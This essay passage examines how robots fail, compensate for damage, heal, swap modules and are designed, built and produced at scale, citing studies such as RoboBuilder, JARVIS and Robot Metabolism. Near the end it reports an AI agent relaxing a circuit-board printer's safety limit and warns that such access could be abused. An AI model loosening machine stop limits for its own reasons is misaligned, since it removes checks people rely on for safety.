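A robot can stop working even when none of its parts has broken. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, is prone to overheating. According to Understanding AI, Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier a G1 could carry a light box for at most five minutes before it had to cool for 30 to 60 minutes. Unitree has improved the design, and the robot can now work for 5 to 15 minutes for every 10 minutes of rest. This raises the share of time it can work from roughly 10 per cent to between 33 and 60 per cent. Other humanoids may overheat less, because Unitree keeps its prices low partly by using cheaper components.

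Other faults appear only after long use. After working for a while, a few of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. The company eventually found that a circuit board in the leg was bending slightly over thousands of steps. Crouching then disconnected a cable, and straightening the leg pushed it back in. A person or another robot inspecting the humanoid while it stood upright could easily have missed the fault.

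Hands are probably less durable than legs, because they have many small moving parts and touch everything the robot handles. Brooks's complaint that nobody has made jointed fingers durable enough for industry supports this.

These accounts describe how robots fail but not how often. To find the mean time between failures (MTBF), an operator would have to log a fleet's running hours and breakdowns, and the result would depend on what counts as a breakdown. If every pause to cool down counted as one, the G1's MTBF would be 15 minutes or less.

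### Working around damage

Robots have been able to compensate for some kinds of damage for twenty years. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that started with almost no information about its own shape. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models of its body that might explain the result. It then chose a next movement for which the models predicted very different outcomes, since that would eliminate the most wrong models. After 16 such movements, it used the best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter, and worked out a new gait.

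Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, made recovery faster by simulating millions of ways for a six-legged robot to walk in advance and storing the best of each type, about 13,000 gaits in all. When damage slows the robot, it tries a promising gait, measures the speed, and adjusts its predictions for similar gaits. It repeats this until a gait it has tested exceeds 90 per cent of the highest speed it now predicts for any gait.

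The robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials to recover. It walked at 0.32 metres a second undamaged, 0.21 with one leg missing and 0.17 with two missing, while a standard hand-designed gait fell to about 0.05 or less when legs were missing. These are medians from 40 runs for each kind of damage, which makes this some of the best-tested evidence on the subject.

The same method worked on an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues tested 14 kinds of damage, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, and the arm usually recovered in less than 30 seconds. But it only had to come within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre, while Figure's humanoid at BMW had to place sheet metal to within 5 millimetres. An arm that recovered only this much accuracy would be too imprecise for many factory jobs.

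More recent studies use heavier robots. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), a 68-kilogram four-legged robot kept walking after one joint suddenly lost power, although the real robot was tested only on flat ground. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes the failure of both hind legs, which forces a robot to drag its body.

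Skild AI trained one controller on 100,000 different simulated robots, so that it would have to adapt to unfamiliar bodies. In the company's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), a four-legged robot learns to walk again seven or eight seconds after engineers cut off its lower legs. Another adapts to a locked knee within two or three seconds. The company presents these as demonstrations and does not give success rates.

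Most of this research is about walking, but a repair robot also has to use its arms. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that a failed leg joint can limit what an arm mounted on the robot can do, because the robot shifts its whole body to extend the arm's reach. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to keep turning an object in a robot hand after one of the hand's 16 joints develops a fault. One network controls the hand as if it were healthy, and a second compares where the joints should be with where they are and adds corrections. In simulation, this worked better than the first network alone. In the tests on a real hand, Deng and colleagues created the faults by altering the commands in software, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a motor burns out or a gear strips.

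All these robots remain broken after they adapt. Adaptation can let a robot finish a shift or reach a workshop, which is valuable in a plant with nobody on duty. But it relies on spare capacity, such as a fifth or sixth leg, and each further fault reduces that capacity. The remaining joints may also wear out sooner because they carry more of the load.

### Materials that heal

Some soft robots can restore their damaged parts. They are made largely of rubbery polymers whose broken chemical bonds can form again when the cut surfaces touch. *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics* (Kashef Tabrizian, Terryn and Vanderborght, 2025) divides the process into five steps: detecting the damage, cleaning the wound, closing it, healing the material, and checking that the repair worked. Most research has focused on the healing step, and people usually still have to help with the process.

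Closing a cut or crack is hard because synthetic materials can't grow into a gap. One solution is to embed metal alloy wires that shrink when an electric current heats them. The wires pull the sides of a crack together, and their heat speeds up the healing. This method has closed cracks a few millimetres wide. Delay can also spoil the repair, because broken bonds gradually re-form with one another on the same surface, leaving fewer to join the two sides.

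Scientific American's *Soft Robots Take Steps toward Independence* describes a Cornell robot that responds to punctures without help. Optical fibres detect the puncture, the material closes it, and the robot moves off in a new direction to escape whatever caused the damage. At the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, Krings, McManigal and Markvicka (2025) built an artificial muscle with a skin that contains liquid metal. ASME's *The Rise of Self-Healing Robots* explains that damage creates new electrical paths through the skin. A current through those paths heats the skin until it melts and seals the hole, then breaks up the paths so that the skin can detect further damage.

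Self-healing materials can take hours to recover from damage. *Self‐Healing and Reprocessable Soft Robots Using 3D Digital Light Printing* describes a material for a swimming robot that regained 89 per cent of its strength 12 hours after researchers cut a sample in half. Another material, used in a gripper, needed five hours at 85 °C to regain 86 per cent.

A bigger limitation is that the materials that heal without heat or another trigger are very soft. Kashef Tabrizian and colleagues report that their stiffness is typically below 1 megapascal, compared with about 200,000 megapascals for steel. Stiffer polymers can also heal, but they usually need a trigger and cannot replace steel gears or copper windings. Self-healing could protect a robot's skin, fingertips or air-driven muscles, but most of what wears out in the robot joint described earlier is metal.

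### Swapping parts and rebuilding a body

A rigid robot can repair itself by replacing the damaged part. Batteries are the easiest part to replace because designers can put them within the robot's reach, with guides and a connector that fits only one way. UBTECH has released a video of its Walker S2 humanoid changing its own battery. Similar designs could work for whole hands or forearms.

A more radical approach is to build the whole robot from identical modules. Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University helped develop a "particle robot" made of discs that cling together with magnets and move by expanding and contracting. ASME's *A Self-Aware Robot that Repairs Itself* reports that the robot can keep working when some discs fail. The physical version had up to two dozen discs, and a simulated version had 100,000.

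Lipson's group then built robots that take in new modules and discard dead ones. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) compare this to how living things absorb food and expel waste. By their definition, a robot with a metabolism must grow without help from outside machinery, though robots made of the same modules may assist. It may receive only energy and material, and the material must be robots or robot parts. *Science Advances* published the study in July 2025.

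The module, called a Truss Link, is a 280-gram bar that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each end has a magnetic ball that turns freely, so two bars can join at almost any angle without precise alignment. A bar detaches by contracting fully, which pulls the magnet back inside its shell.

The main experiment started with six separate bars on a carpeted track. Three formed a triangle and the other three formed a star, and the two shapes then joined. The combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

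With the stick, the robot moved 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope, but this is a smaller achievement than it sounds. Its speed rose from about 11 to 18 centimetres a minute, and it often turned away from the direction of travel. It covered about a quarter less ground with each cycle of movement, and was faster only because a cycle took 16 seconds instead of 36.

### How much of this the robots did themselves

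A person at a keyboard controlled the Truss Links in every physical experiment, by moving individual bars or starting programmed sequences. The bars had no cameras, and no software decided what to build. Columbia Engineering's announcement, *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, reports the gain in speed but doesn't mention the operator.

Folding the tetrahedron was difficult even with an operator. Wyder and colleagues first used simulation to find a suitable ledge and obstacle, then adjusted the real ones over 37 attempts while the operator practised. After the last adjustment, the first success came on the sixth try.

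The team also ran 2,000 simulations in which six bars moved at random for 20 minutes, to find out how often the shapes would form by chance. The flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron appeared in 44 per cent of them, partly because the bars started in favourable positions, but the tetrahedron never appeared. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would have with enough runs, and that the bars could therefore "grow" even if they acted randomly. They may be right, but no successes in 2,000 runs suggests a chance of at most about 0.15 per cent per run. Even at that rate, a tetrahedron would take more than nine days to form on average, so random movement is too slow to replace a controller.

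Two further experiments tested repair. In one, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge so that their magnetic joints came apart on landing, and the operator tried to reassemble them. All three shapes recovered at least once, but several attempts failed, and some bars rolled out of reach. No bar broke, so this repair consisted of reconnecting intact parts.

In the other, the tetrahedron replaced its walking stick. It attached itself to a fresh bar, dropped the "dead" one, toppled over twice to get into position, and picked up the replacement after a little over three minutes. The bars are programmed to let go when their batteries run low, and here the operator triggered the release, so the "dead" bar still had enough power to contract and pull in its magnets. A bar with a burnt-out motor or a completely flat battery could not have done this, and the robot would have had to tear it off.

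### Why magnetic bars are far from gearboxes and circuit boards

Truss Links are easy to assemble because they connect with magnets, but those connections are weak. It takes about 13.7 newtons to pull two connectors apart, roughly the weight of five bars, so a single connection can't lift a tetrahedron, which has six. The joints of an industrial arm have to carry much larger loads without slipping, so they need bolts, and their gears must line up to within a small fraction of a millimetre. A robot replacing such a joint would have to do the kind of precise work that Truss Links use magnets to avoid.

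A Truss Link also contains parts that are difficult to repair, including two geared motors, a microcontroller, a voltage regulator and two lithium batteries. Wyder and colleagues noticed that motor shafts and connectors sometimes came loose after repeated use. Nothing in the experiments could open a link and tighten a shaft. The robot can only discard the whole link and find another, which someone has to make from more than $200 of materials. In the easiest phase of the scale that Freitas and Gilbreath proposed for self-reproducing machines, the machine is supplied with finished modules.

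Modular construction could still matter if the modules became cheap and strong. Lipson argues that there will be too many robots for people to maintain, so they will have to maintain themselves. His co-author Philippe Wyder expects the first uses to be in disaster recovery and space exploration, where sending a technician is difficult or impossible. These are reasons to want such robots, but they do not make the robots easier to build. The study describes applications as "distant but inevitable", though its results support only "distant".

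### One robot mending another

The Columbia team also had one robot help build another. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot, and lifted one corner of a flat arrangement of bars. The bars then moved together to form a second tetrahedron, which took about ten minutes in all. After 61 trials spent improving the set-up, it worked in three of the last ten attempts. Failures came from operator errors, low batteries and lost wireless connections. Here too, the robots assembled working parts, and a person chose the movements.

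Repairing an ordinary robot takes more steps. If an elbow motor fails, the repairer must confirm that the fault is in the motor rather than the cable or controller, then support the arm so that it doesn't drop. It must then remove the cover, disconnect the cables, take out the old motor, fit the new one, reconnect everything, calibrate the joint and test it under load. Robots have demonstrated some of these steps, such as unplugging accessible cables, but several steps involve screws and tools, which robots handle poorly.

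Repair also requires diagnosing the fault. The Cornell robot of 2006 could infer that a leg had become shorter, and that was enough to plan a new gait. Skild AI's robots respond to a jammed wheel because commands to it no longer move them forward. But a worn bearing, a loose cable and a failing motor could all make a joint respond badly, and each needs a different repair. In Agility's case, the repairer would have had to make the robot crouch and measure the connection at the moment it failed. General AI models might help with diagnosis, much of which is reading logs and planning tests, but they would still need a robot to carry out the tests.

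Owners could make these jobs much easier by designing robots for repair. If each forearm came off with one latch, a repair robot could replace it without working out which part inside it had failed. Data centres already have some standard layouts that help, because servers slide into racks in known positions. A robot that could swap a server would have a harder time with a leaking cooling pipe or a burnt cable behind the rack. Factories have both standard tools that a machine can change automatically and old equipment that only a few technicians understand.

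Quick-change parts have drawbacks, too. Every latch and plug adds weight and can fail, and Agility's robots fell over because a connection came loose. Replacing a whole forearm to fix one motor also uses far more components, unless another machine can later take the forearm apart and repair it. That machine would still have to work with the screws, gears and cables that the quick-change design avoided.

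### How much time repairs would take

Even slow and clumsy repairs can be worthwhile if robots break down rarely. Suppose a person needs *T* hours for a typical repair and a robot takes *k* times as long. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the robot needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a repair takes *kT*/*p* hours of robot labour. If robots break down once every *M* running hours, the share of the fleet's running time that goes into repairs is

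*kT*/(*pM*).

Suppose a repair takes a person two hours, and robots work at a fifth of human speed and succeed 50 per cent of the time. Each breakdown then takes an average of 20 hours of robot labour to fix. Repairs take up 10 per cent of the fleet's running time if each robot breaks down every 200 running hours, and all of it if each breaks down every 20. The table keeps the same repair time and speed but varies the success rate and the time between breakdowns. All of these numbers are assumed, not measured.

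| Success per attempt | Breakdown every 20 hours | Every 200 hours | Every 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | Impossible | 50% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the right spare part is always on the shelf, although making enough parts is a large problem in itself.

Better motors and bearings can therefore help as much as greater skill at repairs. A fleet that breaks down a tenth as often can keep running with repairers that succeed a tenth as often. This suggests robots may not need human-like dexterity to maintain themselves, at least for faults that some robot can eventually fix.

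The speed and success rate in the example resemble those of Physical Intelligence's robots on Holson's household tasks. If robots took four to ten times as long as a person and succeeded 52 per cent of the time, repairs would take 8 to 19 per cent of running time with a breakdown every 200 hours. But the household tasks were short, and the company had trained its robots for each one. A two-hour repair might consist of 24 five-minute stages, and at 52 per cent success per stage, a robot would almost never complete all 24 in a row.

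The robot would do much better if it could repeat a failed stage without restarting the whole job. Each stage would then take about two tries, and the job would take about twice as long as one with no failures, provided the robot could notice and undo its mistakes.

Failed attempts can also cause new damage. At a success rate of 50 per cent, there is on average one failed attempt for every successful one. If one failed attempt in five breaks something else, each original fault leads to an average of 1.25 repairs, including repairs of the faults that earlier repairs caused. The share of time spent on repairs rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. At a success rate of 20 per cent, there are four failures for each success. If one in four of those failures causes new damage, every repair creates another fault on average, so the work never ends.

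People could do the same repairs with much less labour. A thousand robots that each ran 8,000 hours a year and broke down every 200 hours would need 40,000 repairs a year. If a technician took two hours per repair, the work would occupy about 44 full-time technicians, compared with 100 of the robots. A million robots would need 44,000 technicians, far fewer than the tens of millions of workers Cotra guesses AI depends on today. Owners would have a reason to automate the repairs if 100 robots cost less than 44 salaries, and they might well automate the common repairs and leave the awkward ones to people.

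Whether a fleet could survive without human help would depend on those awkward repairs. A robot that runs continuously and breaks down every 200 hours has about 44 breakdowns a year. If other robots can't fix 5 per cent of those breakdowns, a robot lasts 4,000 hours on average, or about five and a half months. The fleet would then shrink even if each robot built one new robot a year. At that rate of building, the fleet could keep its numbers steady only if no more than about 2.3 per cent of breakdowns went unrepaired.

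## Whether machines can redesign themselves

A fleet with too many faults that robots can't repair could also change its design to prevent them. For example, a stiffer circuit board or a firmer plug might have kept Agility's humanoids from falling when they crouched. Software has been designing robot bodies for more than 25 years, and language models now do it too, but people have built most of those designs.

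### The design loop

In automated design, a program proposes a robot body, simulates how it would move, scores the result, then changes the design and tries again. This loop can run without human help, but people choose the goal, the scoring method and the permitted parts, and they usually build and test the best design.

*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) automated most of the process of designing and building a robot. A program started with 200 empty designs and added, removed and altered bars, motors and artificial neurons at random, favouring designs that travelled further in simulation. None of the designs moved for the first several tens of generations. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated tests. A 3D printer then made the bodies of three of the best robots, including working joints, in 12 to 22 hours each, and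 people snapped in the motors.

The printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones and crawled 35, 18 and 15 centimetres, or 38.4, 22.5 and 23.4 centimetres when scaled to the simulated size. The first had the lowest simulated score of the three, but it matched that score almost exactly and crawled furthest on a real floor. The other two had crawled 59.6 and 85.1 centimetres in simulation and fell short mainly because their limbs slipped.

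Most random changes to a robot's design don't improve it. In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues used a simulator that also calculates how each feature of the body affects the robot's speed. Their soft robot had 64 internal holes, which could move and change size, and 64 movable patches of muscle. In a flat design, 320 numbers describe these positions and sizes. Changing them one at a time would take 320 simulations per round, but this method gets all 320 effects from one simulation. The simplest version replaces *d* with *d* + *η*∇*v*(*d*), where *d* is the list of numbers, *v*(*d*) is the speed, ∇*v*(*d*) lists the effects, and *η* sets the size of the step.

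After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the design had legs and moved at half its body length per second. People then had to build the robot by printing moulds, casting two silicone halves, sealing them together and connecting an outside air supply. They also covered the robot and the ground in cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator. The robot moved significantly further than one with a random design, but Matthews and colleagues warn that the method may not readily extend to metals and rotary motors, which most industrial robots are made of.

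### Copying without redesigning

A machine can also copy itself without changing its design. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson, 2005) describes a robot made of four identical cubes, each about 10 centimetres wide. Every cube contained a motor, electromagnets and a microprocessor with the full instructions for copying. According to Cornell University's *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the stack bent over, set its top cube on the table and added new cubes to it. A robot cannot reach over another of its own height, so the unfinished copy helped by standing itself up. The process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

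The experimenters supplied the new cubes, and the robot drew its power from the table and followed stored movements. Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University objected to the science journalist Peter Weiss that the robot put complex parts together in a trivial way. He would have been more impressed by a robot that made something complex from simple parts. The cubes belong in the first phase of Freitas and Gilbreath's scale, as do the later Truss Links.

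Ready-made modules can still help with redesign. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), each leg has its own power supply, computer, sensors and motor, and an algorithm searches for good ways to combine several legs into a body. People then build the body by bolting existing legs together, so it needs no new parts.

*Mind the matter* reports that xenobots, small clumps of frog cells in shapes chosen by simulation, can produce similar clumps from loose stem cells in a dish. This has no bearing on factories, because living cells can already grow and stick together, which steel and silicon cannot do.

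### Language models as designers

Most earlier programs searched among robot bodies of a type their programmers had defined. Language models can draw on general engineering knowledge, but much of what they have designed exists only on a computer. In *RobotDesignGPT*, Sontakke, Kumar and Ha (2026) had GPT-4o design 20 animal-like robots, with a little over two rounds of human feedback each. Viewers rated the robots' likeness to the animals 2.93 out of 5 on average, which doesn't measure whether the robots would be useful. In *From Prompt to Prototype* (2026), Claude Fable 5 designed a circuit board with an antenna and an amplifier. It could make hundreds of attempts because each simulation took between two seconds and five minutes, and its task ended with files for a manufacturer.

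Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, used GPT-5 to design flexible robots that move by pulling on cables. Across 14 tasks, 96 per cent of the designs passed basic checks and about 27 per cent did their task in simulation, at an average cost of 73 cents per design. The team built three of the best designs, and they worked. Other designs that did well in simulation could not be built, because their cables passed through solid parts or their motors were far too powerful for their size.

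### When the simulator is wrong

The most thorough test of the whole loop is *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), from MIT. It tested four AI agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents had a stock of construction-kit parts and motors and, for some tasks, a custom part to be 3D printed. They had to design small robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. The agents simulated 12,774 different robots. People built 135 robots by hand, which took about 240 hours.

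The first simulator relied on public data and estimates. Fifteen designs succeeded in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted away from each other. One type of pin held less than a fifth of the load that the simulator assumed.

Searching through many designs makes such errors worse. Suppose one design in a hundred works, and the simulator passes every working design but also 5 per cent of the bad ones. Out of a hundred designs, it passes about one good one and five bad ones, so only about a sixth of the designs that pass actually work. A program that keeps adjusting its designs to raise the score may find even more bad designs that the simulator passes.

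Claude Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator by asking people to measure the parts and comparing its predictions with videos of real runs. With the new version, 66 per cent of the designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real obstacle in at least one of up to three attempts. The share fell from 77 per cent at the easiest level to 42 per cent at the hardest.

Next, each agent watched videos of its robots failing at the two easier levels and redesigned them. In one video, a robot's spoked wheels spun uselessly against a ridge. The agent lowered the friction in its simulator until the simulated robot failed too, then designed a different kind of wheel that worked. One round of changes raised the success rate at these levels from 73 to 93 per cent. Nehme and colleagues point out that the agents had already seen the robots fail on the same course, so the result measures recovery from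 known failures, not success with new designs.

The agents had more trouble when one robot had to cross every obstacle. Each agent could design separate robots for at least nine of the ten easiest obstacles, but when it designed a single robot for all ten, that robot crossed between two and six of them in reality. A factory robot has to meet many requirements at once, including some this test didn't cover, such as lasting for years.

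### A circuit board built by its designer

People built all of those robots, but one agent has both designed and built a much simpler product. In *JARVIS*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm, a circuit-board printer, a machine that places components, and test equipment. A person asked for a filter that removes the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity, and later approved the agent's plan. The agent designed the circuit, printed it in silver ink, placed and soldered the components, and tested the board. The run took 2 hours 39 minutes, and the only person involved stood by the emergency stop.

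The board reduced the hum to about 1/340 of its original strength, better than the target of 1/100, but it also weakened low frequencies slightly. The agent worked out why and drew an improved board, but it only simulated building that one. It therefore completed one round of the loop and the design stage of a second.

This is the clearest case so far of an AI system designing, making and testing a physical device. The circuit was very simple, with four resistors, four capacitors and no chips. As with the robot tests described earlier, a single success is also consistent with a success rate as low as 5 per cent.

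### Why hardware changes slowly

A company can send new control software to every robot overnight and restore the old version if something goes wrong. But a new joint housing may need a new mould, new clamps, a new inspection routine and a supplier willing to make it. The robots already in use keep the old housing until someone replaces it, and the company has to stock spares of both versions.

Faster design does little to shorten this process. Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers need two weeks to design a part and ten more for tooling, samples and tests. An AI that designed the part instantly would cut the cycle from twelve weeks to ten, which allows about five rounds a year. Software that changed every week would go through 52. If every round improved performance by 2 per cent, the hardware would be about 10 per cent better after a year, while the software would be 2.8 times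 as good because it had gone through more rounds.

3D printers and computer-controlled machine tools avoid part of the delay, because they can make a new shape from a new file. But printing is slow (Lipson and Pollack's robots took 12 to 22 hours each), and printed plastic can't replace a hardened gear or a magnet. Designers can also limit themselves to parts that suppliers already sell. The agents at MIT did this for everything except the custom part, but their robots were still not easy to build, because nobody had asked the agents to make assembly easy. The median successful robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the simplest robot that did the same task. In an analysis of how the robots were assembled, earlier pieces blocked the way for about 20 later ones.

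### Rearranging production for machines

Robots would need less dexterity in a factory redesigned around them. Binder argues that production requires skilled hands today because people designed every process for workers who have them. A robot doesn't need to grip a drill and pull its trigger, for example, since the drill can be part of the arm.

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, goes further in *Toward deep automation*. He expects advanced factories to use long chains of simple machines, each making one movement, and thinks humanoids are too slow, clumsy and expensive for mass production. In his example, a product requires 1,000 movements. A thousand general-purpose robots could each build whole products, or a thousand simple machines could each make one movement as the products pass by. If a simple machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as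 fast, the chain makes a thousand times as many products per dollar spent on machines.

That calculation leaves out design costs and stoppages. If each device jammed once in a million movements, a chain of a thousand would jam about once every thousand products. Storage between the devices would keep one jam from stopping the whole chain, but something would still have to clear the jam. A chain built for one product may also be useless for the next, which is how IBM's keyboard plant and Apple's Macintosh factory failed. Drexler answers that AI will make new machines cheap to design, so AI's ability to design machines matters more to him than its ability to control robots.

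There is good evidence for the general idea. Factories have used special-purpose machines for a century, and UBTECH's plant has fixed stations to drive the screws in its humanoids. The evidence that AI can do the rearranging is much weaker. Drexler cites a BBC report about a Chinese chess-playing robot whose arm would have pushed its price up to about $40,000. Mr Tang, whose company developed the robot, says that using AI in the engineering cut the cost to $1,000. That is a company's claim about a toy, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from ordinary cost-cutting.

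Zhou and colleagues give a small but better-documented example. Their agent designed the holders that carry circuit boards between machines, with tabs for a two-fingered gripper. The arm removes a finished board by lowering the board's frame over a fixed pin that pushes the board out, so the robot never has to pick up the thin board itself. The other machines on the bench were standard models, and the arm changed the printer's tools as a person would.

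Drexler accepts that assembling unique parts into new production machines is hard to automate. He considers this difficulty unimportant because such assembly is rare, and he expects people to help where necessary. That is reasonable if the aim is cheap products, but in an industry without people, machines would have to do the rare jobs too, including building and repairing the production chains.

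### What machines can change now

AI systems can already change a machine's software and settings with little help. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its own programs for an unfamiliar robot dog. AI can also design simple printed parts and small machines made from standard components, though people have assembled almost all of them. One exception, the filter board, has no moving parts. In these experiments, no AI system produced an industrial robot or redesigned the chips it was running on.

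| Type of change | Example | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | JARVIS adjusts its printer for each board | Stood by the emergency stop |
| Software | Opus 4.7 programs a robot dog | Plugged in the laptop and approved commands |
| Simple circuit | JARVIS builds a filter | Stated the need and approved the plan |
| Small machine | RoboBuilder's obstacle-crossing robots | Built and tested every robot |

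An agent that can change a machine's settings may also be able to change the limits that make the machine stop. The circuit-board printer normally will not print on a surface that is too uneven. The agent relaxed this limit after printing the circuit, because the ink had raised the surface, and restored it for the next board. The change was justified, but an agent with the same access could also relax a limit for a bad reason.

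## How fast robots could be built and which parts hold production back

A better robot design has little effect until factories can build it in large numbers. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate that AI-run robots could double in number about once a year with today's physical technology. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière start instead from existing factories and parts suppliers. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and ask how quickly production could catch up with demand.

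### Output in 2025

Their estimates for five types of robot differ enormously, both in numbers and in growth:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robots with four legs) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

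The trend for humanoids is the fastest and the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand takes far less new capacity than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Present sales are therefore a poor guide to demand for robots that can. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031, which Denain and Rivière consider very speculative. They still give the trend some weight, since humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, and manufacturers have hardly begun to automate it.

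Four-legged robots are a better guide because people buy them for work, mainly inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

Most industrial robots are arms. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before. China received 59 per cent of them. The number in use grew by 9 per cent to 5 million, which implies that roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. At that rate of growth, annual installations would take more than nine years to double.

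### Why counts of humanoids differ

Estimates of humanoid sales in 2025 range from 7,000 to 20,000. The lowest comes from the same federation, which counted humanoids for the first time this year. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), the federation counts only robots that look roughly human and work autonomously in places designed for people, though they don't need legs. It leaves out consumer and military models.

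Market research firms get higher numbers. Omdia counted 13,317 deliveries, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid robots the first steps in the factory* (2026). Robotics and Automation News (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's estimate of 16,000 installations, and CGTN (2026) gives IDC's figure of about 18,000 shipments. These figures differ partly because the firms count different events, and a robot can leave the factory months before a customer installs it. Totals also depend on whether smaller robots are included. IDC credits the Chinese company AgiBot with about 5,200 humanoids, but only 1,300 of them were full-size. Figures for individual manufacturers also differ. Unitree sold 4,200 humanoids according to All About Industries, and more than 5,000 according to *Humanoid robot production surged tenfold 2025 commercial deployments remain limited*.

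The firms agree much more closely about growth. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to GDN Online (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total above 22,000. Both firms' figures imply a doubling time of about six months, so the trend has continued since Epoch's data ended. Growth has already been faster than at least one forecast. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese output would grow by up to 94 per cent this year. If worldwide shipments grew at that rate, Counterpoint's figures would imply about 31,000 robots in 2026, but 22,000 had already shipped by the end of June.

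It is less clear what the robots are used for. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), which gives the same total as Smart Analytics, puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent of shipments. Counterpoint Research puts manufacturing at 13 per cent and warehousing at 5 per cent, with more than 60 per cent going to entertainment, research and producing training data. "Commercial" may include robots that companies hire out to dance at events. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging factory work. They also fit what Susanne Bieller, the robotics federation's secretary general, told Reuters about carmakers, who were among the keenest early customers but were trying out robots in single or double digits per plant.

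### What happened when demand jumped

A robot that could replace a manual worker cheaply would be in far greater demand than any robot is now. To estimate how production might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at wars, when governments suddenly wanted far more of a complex product. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand jumped. The last column divides the second factor by the first.

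| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

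Epoch uses a growth multiplier of 1.4 to 2.2, the range for the most comparable cases, and applies it to robots. Quadruped output currently grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold, so output would double every five to seven months, which Epoch rounds to five to eight. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, the study gives a doubling time of 10 to 16 months, although the same arithmetic gives up to 20 months for arms alone.

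Robot production could grow faster or slower than this comparison suggests. A market for robot workers could be worth much more than any of these products, and manufacturers would then spend more to remove obstacles. But robot companies can't order car factories to make robots, as wartime governments could order them to build tanks. Even with wartime urgency and ample public money, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

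### Building and staffing the factories

Production can't grow much faster than it does now until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China with unlimited funding, though ten to twelve months is more usual there. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, but converting an existing car factory can be much faster. Ford's plant in Louisville took eight to ten months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles.

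Binder's growth estimate includes a six-month wait for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction. That pace is normal in China but about twice as fast as in the West.

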